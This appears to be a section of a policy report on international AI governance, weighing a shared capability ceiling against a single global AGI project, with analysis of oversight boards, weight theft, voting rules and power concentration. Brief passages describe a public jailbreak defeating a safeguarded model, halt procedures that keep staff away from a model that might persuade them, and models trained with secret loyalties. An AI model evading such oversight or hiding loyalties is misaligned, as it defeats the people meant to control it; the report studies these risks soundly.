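But competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, but it is plausible. A monopoly would lose this benefit, because researchers and customers who thought the project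 was reckless could not go to a more careful competitor.

### When may the ceiling rise?

A firm rule about when to raise the ceiling would make it harder for the governing body to give in to pressure. Finke compares seven kinds of conditions for relaxing it by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify that they have been met, how much sovereignty they leave to member states, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties.

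| Condition for raising the ceiling | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events let a state withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
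| Safety and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the condition later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

The global project scores well on verifiability because anyone can see whether it exists. It scores low on sovereignty because it might become very powerful compared with any single member. Finke rates its accuracy medium because it would deal with the danger only indirectly, by letting its members spend more on safety without fear of being overtaken.

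A rating of medium seems generous. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the original limit, so the project would be the only developer to benefit from the higher one. The project's existence would then be the reason for raising its limit, even if its researchers had learned nothing about safety. The Scher et al. agreement avoids this by making a cautious global project only one of several conditions.

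Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for raising the ceiling, but it's hard to judge. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions, and none got answers to all ten. The developers then opened the test to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded. A governing body that saw only the first result could have raised the ceiling in good faith.

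An expert council could judge such evidence, but member governments might disagree with it about how much risk to accept or which risks matter. Finke therefore suggests postponing the choice of condition. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. The parties would have to agree to them, and if they could not do so in that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, but Finke includes this only because a country outside the agreement might catch up.

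This separates the people who write the condition from those who would benefit from meeting it. The weakness is the deadline, because a government that wanted to end the ceiling could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. Under the whaling commission's rules, the limit stays until three quarters of the votes go against it. A ceiling that stayed in place until members agreed to raise it would be much harder to remove by stalling, though governments might be less willing to accept one. Finke found no model among the eight arms-control and environmental agreements he surveyed. None defines when it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave.

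### Separating the builder from the limit-setter

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it, largely because the two roles conflicted, and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Miotti's 2023 version of MAGIC would repeat the arrangement Congress abandoned, since one organisation would do the research and set everyone's thresholds. MacAskill's plan would let the project's biggest shareholder decide whether to start a larger run.

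Companies are still mostly in charge of their own limits. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and oversight by their own boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that Congress give a board of civilian technical experts the legal power to forbid a training run on a new scale. Researchers would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before training, after the main training run, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Work could continue each time only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

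This puts the burden of proof where NASA should have put it. Requiring a supermajority helps too. Suppose a board has nine members, each with a 30% chance of wrongly approving a run. If they judge independently, at least five members approve it about 10% of the time, and at least seven do so about 0.4% of the time. If the promise of a cancer drug raises each member's chance of wrongly approving it to 60%, those figures rise to 73% and 23%. Pressure that affects the whole board at once accounts for most of the risk, and a supermajority reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

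The president would presumably choose the members, with the Senate's consent, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An administration that wanted to go faster could pick optimists. The paper cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried. So the answer may depend largely on which experts are chosen. An international project could let each member state appoint somebody, so at least no single government would choose them all.

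Any technical employee who saw an imminent danger could also order a halt to a run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would stay away from the model so that it could not talk them out of it. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. This is a good way to deal with a model that suddenly behaves strangely, but it would do less against a slow rise in what everyone considers normal, because the staff would have got used to it too.

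Regular reports are more useful for a slow rise. The paper would require one every few months and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. It notes that OpenAI's policy used a factor of 2, Anthropic's 4 and Google DeepMind's 6. Even if the project bought no more chips, algorithms improving at the earlier pace would trigger a report every 7, 14 or 18 months, respectively.

The paper admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. If the board followed its own rules, it might have to refuse for many years, which brings back MIRI's objection. A separate board would be better placed to refuse than the laboratory's director, but it would still hear the same promises. It would also depend on the laboratory for most of its information, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned inspectors would.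 Giving the board its own small research staff and some computing power would reduce that dependence.

### Theft and leaks

Even if the project kept to its ceiling, someone could steal its best model and train it further, and the project's board could not stop them. Improving an existing model usually takes much less computing power than training a new one, so a hidden site too small to build a frontier model might still be large enough to train a stolen one past the ceiling.

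In a race, a stolen model loses much of its value within a year because better ones come out. Under a fixed ceiling, it would remain as good as any legal model. The project would therefore have to keep its models secure for as long as the ceiling lasted. A 5% yearly chance of theft means a 40% chance of at least one theft over ten years and 64% over twenty.

No company can offer much better than that against a determined government. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, says it is "currently not possible" to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND expects that doing so will require help from national security agencies. This favours a public project, which could get that help from the start. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which gives some idea of the work a careful developer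 has to do.

With several developers under one ceiling, the best models would all be about equally capable, so a spy would only need to steal from the developer with the weakest security. Suppose nine developers each have a 2% chance per year of having their model weights stolen, and a tenth has a 20% chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 33%. If the tenth developer met the others' standard, it would be 18%, so a common security rule would cut the risk by almost half without a merger. A single project would still be safer if its own risk stayed below 18%. It probably would, even though every spy agency would target it and some of its employees would come from rival states.

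A single well-guarded project would probably protect model weights better than several developers would, but a spy inside it could learn more about training methods. A spy at one of ten companies would learn only how that company trains its models, whereas the single project would hold everyone's discoveries.

The project would also be a single target only if it ran its models where it trained them. Serving a billion people would take many data centres, each of which would need the weights in readable form. Members who wanted their own copies would add more targets. A project that took security seriously would have to limit how widely it used its models, which would disappoint governments that had joined for the benefits.

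Security can interfere with the other safeguards too. *Safety Features* proposes disconnecting the training site from outside networks, so nobody could shut it down remotely. Even the president would have to send the order through a designated person inside. To use their kill switches, the foreign leaders in MacAskill's plan would therefore need either a trusted officer at the site or a cable into the building, which a hacker might use.

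## Would governments and companies join?

An independent board or a foreign kill switch is useful only if the United States and China accept it, since they control about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The two governments discussed AI several times in 2026 and agreed to warn each other of serious accidents, which is a much smaller commitment than a joint laboratory or a capability ceiling.

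### The United States

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would give up the option of building AGI alone in exchange for 52% of a joint project. Forethought presents this as a good deal for the United States, because it would entrench its dominance through a monopoly it largely controlled.

The other members would share the cost, contribute researchers and give the United States priority access to advanced chips. Some of the best American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project, and accept its security rules, than an American one. The money matters most if training becomes as expensive as MacAskill expects. If one run cost $1 trillion, the other eight founders would pay about $150 billion of it. If it cost $6.6 billion, as the Oxford Blueprint projected for 2028, they would pay about $1 billion, which a large American company could cover by itself. The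 promise about chips is worth less, since American companies are already Nvidia's biggest customers.

MacAskill also lists threats that other countries could make. Countries that supply the chip industry could refuse to sell to the United States, or sell to China instead. Others could forbid their citizens to work on American AI, close their markets to it, or start an "Airbus for AGI" and threaten to cut corners on safety. The most extreme threats he lists are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

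MacAskill admits that governments would not do most of this today. He thinks it would become plausible if leaders expected AI to rise rapidly from human level to superintelligence, because a country left out might then lose all its power. He considers two views that officials in Washington might hold. In the first, they think AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet, and sharing the cost is a relatively large part of the project's appeal. In the second, they believe algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, or the economy might start doubling annually. He thinks the project is more likely to happen if officials hold the second view, but that they are more likely to hold the first.

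The second belief could also make the United States race harder. Suppose it would get a share s of the gains from a joint project, or would win everything with probability p by going alone. Let r_J and r_A be the chances of catastrophe in each case. Joining is then better if

s × (1 − r_J) > p × (1 − r_A)

The comparison omits the size of the prize because it would multiply both sides. With s = 52%, p = 80%, r_J = 10% and r_A = 20%, going alone is worth 0.64 and joining 0.47. If threats from other countries cut p to 60% and raised r_A to 30%, going alone would be worth only 0.42, so joining would be better. These numbers are invented, but they show that a belief in rapid progress helps the project mainly by making threats credible or by making going alone look riskier. That belief could also help if American leaders thought that half of an enormous gain was nearly as good as all of it.

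The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", but it has not reached MacAskill's conclusion. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on November 19, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The next day his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's argument applies to any ceiling that binds both countries, with or without a joint laboratory, because the leader would have to stop while the follower caught up.

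A project without the United States could not enforce a capability ceiling. American companies would have about three quarters of the world's AI computing power and no reason to stop at the ceiling, so the project would limit only its own members.

### China

China would give up its independent AI industry, or at least the most advanced part of it, and would want to know who controlled the replacement. MacAskill's plan encourages China to join but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse to accept that. China could buy at most the 23% of shares on offer, and as a country in good standing it would get roughly another 1%, mostly because of its population. This would be the largest foreign stake, but 24% of the votes is well short of the third China would need to block a major decision, and the United States, its main rival, could direct the project.

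In return, members could buy frontier chips. This would have been more attractive a few years ago. China can now buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but Bessent says it has ordered few while it tries to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. So the United States still has something to offer, but each new restriction gives China another reason not to depend on American chips.

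Chinese officials sound keener on international rules than American ones do. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in July, and in Shenzhen he asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. A country that is behind has less to lose from a limit, so we would expect this whether or not Chinese leaders worry about superintelligence. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue for cooperation in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, including joint discussions of safety tests and better communication about accidents. But Sun also writes that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities will be hard to achieve in the near term, and that cooperation should begin with less sensitive subjects. Frontier AI is probably now a sensitive subject too.

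The official talks have roughly followed that advice. The two governments first met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that people must always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reports that its first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations.

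Later that month the leaders met in Washington and agreed on a channel for handling AI accidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. The White House called the next round a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised to hold it by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

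Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China expected to compare how they review advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). This comparison is the most useful part of the talks for a ceiling, because governments must agree on how to recognise a level of capability before they can forbid it. A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had explained in public who would staff the planned alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

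Both governments were also guarding their technology more closely. The Next Web reported in September that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes how talks about the alert system continued alongside such accusations. China has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Its ministries say the aim is to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, and that normal international cooperation could continue. But a joint laboratory would need its Chinese staff to bring some of the same technologies with them.

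If the project formed without China, its members would exclude China from AI-related trade unless China stayed below the compute threshold. China would probably accept the exclusion and continue more slowly with its own chips. The members' lead would then shrink for as long as they stayed at the ceiling. They could raise the ceiling, try to cut off China's remaining supplies, or threaten force, but none of these is likely to keep everyone at human level for long.

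### Allies and chip suppliers

The other founders in MacAskill's plan give up less because most have no frontier AI developer. They would gain a say in major decisions, a combined 15% of the profits, and protection against an AGI that belongs to the United States alone, which MacAskill thinks is the outcome they should fear most.

The founders' best argument is their place in the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-making machines with mirrors and lasers from Germany. Japan supplies many of the chemicals, and South Korea supplies most of the high-bandwidth memory. The founders could threaten to withhold these supplies, but the United States could retaliate at once, because ASML gets its machines' light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego. The threat would also take effect slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working for years. And Taiwan, the home of TSMC,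 is not a founder.

MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible, because he asks so little of the United States, which would still make most of the decisions. That makes the United States more likely to sign, but it also makes the project less valuable to its allies, who would risk a quarrel with their main protector to join a project that the United States could mostly run without them.

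The allies' behaviour in 2026 suggests that they want common rules and an industry of their own. On September 22 the leaders or ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed agreed thresholds. This body would resemble an inspectorate for a ceiling, but the statement doesn't say anyone would have to stop at the threshold. Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed. The United States, Britain and Japan, also founders in MacAskill's plan, did not, and neither did China, France or India. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during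 Britain's coming G20 presidency.

Ten weeks later, on December 2, seven European governments did launch a joint laboratory with the European Commission, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The seven are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. According to the French president's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the laboratory will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work on frontier models expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

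EFAI is the closest thing to an official "CERN for AI" so far. Its purpose is to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers, and it does not require anyone else to stop developing AI. Its budget is about a thirtieth of what Juijn and colleagues wanted for a European laboratory. At the end of the same Paris conference, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

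Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission backed both the September statement and the December laboratory. Wanting every frontier model tested is consistent with wanting some of those models to be European. But governments that have just paid for their own laboratory will be harder to persuade to close it, or to merge it into one where the United States has 52% of the votes. If an exclusive project formed without them, they would presumably put more money into EFAI. ASML, whose machines the project would need, also has a financial interest in who builds the models, because it has been the largest shareholder in the French developer Mistral since 2025.

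### States with no AI industry

Most countries would give up almost nothing now by accepting a ban on frontier training, because they were never going to do any. But they would lose the chance to build an industry later, and they would have to rely on others' promises of access to frontier AI.

In return, MacAskill's plan offers countries outside the founding group access to some models, promises about their sovereignty and part of the profits. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and all 184 UN members outside the group, with 7.5 billion people between them, were in good standing, India would get about 1% of the profit, or $10 billion, which is $7 a person. Nigeria would get $1.8 billion, or $8 a person. Tuvalu, with some 10,000 people, would get $270 million, or $27,000 a person, because half of the countries' share is split equally between them. Larger countries would probably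 care more about the access and the promises than about the money.

Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for a new Baruch Plan, argues that a perfect treaty with 100 signatures would achieve nothing unless the United States and China also signed, so he thinks the decision rests with their two leaders. Those two countries do have to stop first. Once they had, other countries would matter more, because a company or government that wanted to exceed the ceiling would look for somewhere to put its chips, and a country with cheap electricity and no treaty obligations could offer a site. The latest American restrictions on rented computing power abroad already address a version of this problem.

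Al Jazeera reported that on November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked all countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. States without an AI industry would have the most influence in a process like that. Guterres did not ask for a joint AI laboratory. MacAskill considers a UN project more legitimate than the one he proposes and more likely to include China, but less feasible and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

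### The companies

Companies can't sign a treaty, but they have the staff, the models and considerable political influence. In MacAskill's plan, one or more of them would win the contract to build models for the project to own, and the rest could keep selling ordinary AI. Under MAGIC, they would all have to stop large training runs.

The heads of the leading AI companies have often asked for international control. At Davos in January, Hassabis said he would support a pause if everyone joined. He also imagined the best minds in the world working together in an equivalent of CERN to "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. In the exchange, which the blog New Savanna reprints, he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards.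 He called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". Robert Wright, whose newsletter was the blog's source, remarked that the promise to support a pause was easy to make because nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon.

Hassabis's wording is also ambiguous about a ceiling. The laboratory he describes would still take the final steps to AGI, though carefully. He might want it to stop at human level, but he did not say so.

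At the AI summit in India in February, Sam Altman of OpenAI joined Hassabis in asking for an institution modelled on the IAEA, and Amodei called for enforced red lines. An inspectorate like the IAEA would regulate their companies but leave them separate.

The agreement that governments offered companies was much weaker. On November 9, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with six countries, including France and Canada. According to The Next Web, the signatories agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Meta or Google, which employs Hassabis.

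Governments have pushed a leading company aside before. In July 1962 the telephone company AT&T launched Telstar, a communications satellite it had paid for itself, and it wanted to build a whole system. The following month Congress created Comsat and gave it the American role in international satellite communications. AT&T and other carriers could buy up to half of Comsat's shares, and AT&T became the largest shareholder. AT&T accepted this fairly calmly, but it had lost only a promising sideline to its telephone and cable business. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose control of their main product to an international project, so they would fight harder, and governments might have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars to buy them out.

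Companies in member states would have to obey the law or leave if the project formed without them. Moving would be hard, because a new host would need tens of thousands of advanced chips from a supply chain the members mostly control. Most companies would do better to stay, sell models below the threshold, and lobby to raise it.

### A shared limit or a merger

A common limit leaves each country the industry it already has, up to the ceiling. A merger takes that industry away and gives back a share in a joint one. Let B be what a country gains from a lower risk of disaster, F what it gives up by never going above the ceiling, I the value of its own frontier industry below the ceiling, V the value of the joint project and s the country's share in it. The country then accepts

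- a common limit if B > F
- a merger if B + sV > F + I

If both arrangements reduce the risk equally, a country gives up more under the merger whenever its own AI industry (I) is worth more than its share of the project (sV). Computing power is a rough guide to the value of a country's industry. The United States has about 75% of the world's computing power and would own 52% of MacAskill's project, so it would break even only if the project were worth 1.44 times as much as all the national industries combined (75 ÷ 52). It could be, because a monopoly can charge more and avoids duplicated work. Nigeria has almost no AI industry to lose, so nearly any share would be a gain. A merger is therefore most attractive to countries with little AI industry, whose cooperation matters least at the start.

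The calculation leaves out which country is ahead, which the United States and China both seem to care about more than profit. Under a common limit, Chinese companies could catch up with American ones at the ceiling. This would not take long, since according to Amodei American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. MacAskill's project, a monopoly with an American majority, would preserve the American lead by law. The United States might therefore prefer it to a common limit, while China would almost certainly prefer the limit. If the two countries owned the laboratory equally, as Goldstein and Salib propose, the United States would lose its lead and would not have a majority.

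This makes the common limit the more natural compromise between the United States and China. Neither would have to hand over its companies or let people it accuses of theft work on its best models. Copying would also do less harm under a limit, because an outsider who distilled a legal model would get one that was still below the limit. The American objection about the lead remains, and it is likely to go away only if the United States fears superintelligence more than it fears China.

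### What ITER shows about joint projects

ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in the south of France, is the best evidence on how rivals build something together. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the collaboration to Ronald Reagan in 1985, and the members signed the final agreement in 2006. They spent much of the last few years before signing arguing about whether to build in France or Japan. Japan agreed to the French site in exchange for extra research facilities at home and about a fifth of the staff posts, although it pays only about a tenth of the cost.

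Europe pays about 45% of the construction cost and the other six members pay about 9% each, and all seven get the knowledge. Most of the contributions are parts, not money, because every member wants its own manufacturers to learn how to make them. South Korea and Europe each built sections of the same vacuum vessel, for example. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of some sections did not fit together well enough to weld and that cooling pipes on another component had cracked, and repairs have taken years.

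The members originally expected to pay about €5 billion and start the machine in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and in 2024 the managers announced that they would need another €5 billion and that research would begin in 2034. That is 27 years after the agreement took effect, rather than the planned nine.

An AI laboratory would have some of ITER's problems. Members would argue over the site, and each would want data centres, contracts and jobs at home. But construction should be much quicker, because the laboratory would buy thousands of identical chips, whereas ITER needs enormous parts that nobody has made before. Most of the delay would come from the negotiations.

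ITER has also survived strain among its members. The United States left in 1999 and came back in 2003, and Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. This is encouraging, but ITER's members give up less than members of an exclusive AI project would. ITER has no monopoly on fusion research, and China and several private companies are building their own fusion machines. Members also gain no quick military advantage from what they learn, such as how to make a better magnet.

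Delay would matter more to a project competing in a race than to one enforcing a ceiling. Suppose an AI laboratory planned to take three years and, like ITER, took three times as long. If the leaders' effective compute grew almost eightfold a year, as in the earlier estimate, the six extra years would put the laboratory behind by a factor of about 200,000 in effective compute. Growth would probably slow before then, but the laboratory would still have become irrelevant long before it opened. If a ceiling already held everyone else in place, the frontier would not have moved while the laboratory was being built.

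Even then, a delay in opening the laboratory would do some harm, because the ceiling might not last. At the 6% yearly risk of collapse implied by *AI 2040*, an agreement has a 17% chance of failing within three years and a 43% chance within nine, and a laboratory that opened late would have produced no safety research in the meantime. The delay would be far worse if the ceiling took effect only when the laboratory was ready, since companies could keep racing while governments argued about the site. Governments that wanted both the ceiling and the laboratory would do better to bring the ceiling into force first and argue about the laboratory afterwards.

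## Legitimacy and the concentration of power

Political objections to a single project usually take one of three forms. The first is about consent, since a ceiling that a few governments brought into force would bind eight billion people, most of whom had no say in it. The second is that the project may serve its strongest member, and the third is that whoever controls the project may use its AI to rule. These problems need different remedies. Giving every country a vote would help with consent, but it would not stop a group of officials inside the laboratory from ignoring the votes and using the AI to take power.

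### Who has a say

MacAskill concedes that his nine founding states are unrepresentative and that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population. The nine have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. He thinks a small coalition may be the only feasible way for anyone except the United States to influence AGI. A UN-led project would be more legitimate, but it would take longer to agree on and could end in deadlock.

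*AGI and World Government*, another of Forethought's notes, argues that including everybody would gain little over a large coalition. Going from one ruler to a coalition of several hundred million people multiplies the number represented by several hundred million, while going from that coalition to all eight billion multiplies it by only another ten or so. This measures the variety of moral views in charge, which may well matter most for the distant future. It does not answer the objection about consent, because the coalition would still exclude about nine tenths of humanity.

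The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The note suggests that global democracy might therefore make the project more authoritarian. But people who want a strong leader at home do not necessarily want a foreign one in charge of the world's best AI.

Bostrom measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. If the American government owned AGI and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient for the world would be 0.96. If anyone could buy shares, it might be 0.90 to 0.92, about as unequal as share ownership is now. By the same method, MacAskill's project would score about 0.6, assuming that countries outside the founding group bought all the shares on offer and that each group's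 stake was spread evenly over its people. Ownership would therefore be far more equal than in the other two cases, but the United States would have 52% of the votes, which gives it complete control of ordinary decisions. If the coefficient measured control over the size of the next training run instead, it would again be 0.96.

The complaint about consent also applies to having no ceiling. If a private company builds superintelligence, a handful of people may control it, as Scher and colleagues warn, and most of the world would have no vote on that either. A limit that applied to everybody, including the project, would be fairly easy to defend to people who had no vote on it, because it would protect them from a danger imposed by others. A ban that exempted the project would be harder to defend, because outsiders would give up the technology and still bear the risk of the project's mistakes.

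### How to count the votes

A project that admitted every state would still need a voting rule. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that after the Second World War about 45% of international organisations gave members equal votes and decided by majority, 35% required unanimity, and 20% gave some members more votes than others, often based on money.

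Equal votes protect members from one another. Chatham House credits them with preventing any one country from abusing its position at CERN. However, they would also give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Powerful states also tend to reject equal votes when the decisions bind them. They accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly but, according to Forethought, made sure its resolutions would not be binding. The United States wanted weighted votes in the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, and stayed out when it didn't get them. A capability ceiling would fail if the United States stayed out or left over its voting rule.

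Allocating votes in proportion to investment makes it easier to recruit powerful states, but it gives weaker members more reason to fear exploitation, and compliance tends to be lower. In an AI project, the largest investors would also have the most to gain from a bigger model.

The Seabed Authority's council uses a voting compromise that might suit a capability ceiling. It divides its members into four groups, such as large consumers of minerals and developing countries. An important decision needs two thirds of the members and must also pass in each group separately. To raise the ceiling, an AI project could require separate majorities among countries with frontier developers, countries that supply chips, and everyone else. The United States and China would presumably each insist on a veto as well.

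Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way and suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and v votes cost v² units of money. A member that cares ten times as much about a decision buys about ten times as many votes and pays a hundred times as much. Stronger preferences therefore carry more weight, but the rising price of each extra vote limits their influence. This would be a poor way to decide on a ceiling, though, because influence would also depend on wealth. A country that expected a trillion dollars from superintelligence could easily outbid a poor one that feared extinction.

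Deadlock, the usual objection to a UN-wide body, would be less harmful here than in most organisations, because the ceiling would stay where it was if members could not agree to raise it. The compute cap is an exception, since it has to fall as algorithms improve. If members could not agree to lower it, effective compute would keep growing. The treaty could prevent this by lowering the cap on a fixed schedule unless members voted to stop.

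### States that never signed

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The project's members could ban frontier training on their own territory, but their treaty would not make it illegal in Brazil if Brazil had not joined.

The project's members could put economic pressure on other countries to join, as the major trading powers did in 1995. Some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) disliked parts of the treaty that created the World Trade Organization. The major powers responded by leaving the old agreement and joining the new one, so anyone who wanted to keep the same trading terms with them had to follow. Forethought reports that some countries complained of coercion but had little choice. MacAskill's plan to exclude uncooperative states from AI-related trade would work in much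 the same way. A country that gave in would at least have formally consented. But the treaty would be void under the Vienna Convention if members had obtained that consent by unlawfully threatening force.

The UN Security Council can bind states that refuse to sign a treaty. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. In 2004 the Council ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, regardless of which treaties the state had signed. A similar resolution could forbid training above the cap everywhere. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and Russia did not object, they could probably make it universal law. A coalition that left China out would face a Chinese veto. MacAskill's plan bypasses the UN, but his coalition would need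 the UN to bind the rest of the world by law.

States do not always obey the UN Security Council. It ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons in 2006, and North Korea has built dozens since.

A holdout could also give members a legal excuse to leave. Members normally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, but the Vienna Convention makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests that one likely example would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A court might rule, though, that the drafters had plainly foreseen this.

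### Fewer rivals, more governments

A lawful project could still serve its strongest member. Its managers would decide which problems the models worked on and which government heard about a discovery first. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would control most of these decisions. The draft treaty requires a larger majority to set limits on the AI's values, and those limits are meant to stop it from being loyal to any single country or person. This clause is valuable, but a model with no special loyalty to the United States would still work on American priorities if American managers chose its tasks.

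The other members would also have no way to discipline the United States. Chatham House notes that CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If the other founding members in MacAskill's proposal tried to suspend the United States, they would lose the vote and would probably lose half the project's computers.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about the danger that somebody might use the project to rule. They compare one Western project with several. A single project would have more resources than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI to protect their own interests. It would also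 be closer to the American government, since a president has limited attention to divide among projects.

Davidson and Hadshar worry in particular about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to secretly serve a particular person or group. Experts at a rival company might discover this, but in a monopoly the people best able to find a secret loyalty might be the ones who put it there.

Governments could reduce these dangers by requiring the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and by restricting its right to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. But unlike companies that must compete to survive, a monopoly would share its models only because a rule required it. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project with huge power from ignoring the rule. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralisation does more harm than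 good.

That conclusion needs some adjustment for an exclusive project under a ceiling. One of their main objections is that a single Western project would probably intensify the race with China, and a ceiling that also bound China would mostly remove that problem. They also put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, and accept that a high enough risk could outweigh the danger from concentrated power. But the Western project they consider would still have a Chinese rival. An exclusive international project would have none, which strengthens their argument about power.

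Other governments inside the project could provide some of the scrutiny that rivals provide now. MacAskill argues that each member would fear domination by the others and so demand checks and balances, and that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. Suppose each of the nine founding governments has a 10% chance of coming under the control of someone who would misuse the project. If one government controls the project, the risk of misuse is 10%. If misuse requires six of the nine and the chances are independent, the risk is below 0.01%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since democracies can weaken at the same time for the same reasons. The lower figure also applies only to decisions that need six governments, and the risk is still 10% wherever the United States can act alone.

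These checks would protect members better than outsiders. Nine governments could watch one another closely and still agree to dictate to the other 184. *AGI and World Government* considers who could stop them. If a company became too powerful, its government could use the police and army against it. If one government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or cut off its chip supply. These threats would be less effective against a coalition, which would have more military power and could include the entire chip supply chain. Adding governments to the project therefore makes it harder for outsiders to restrain, even though it strengthens the internal checks.

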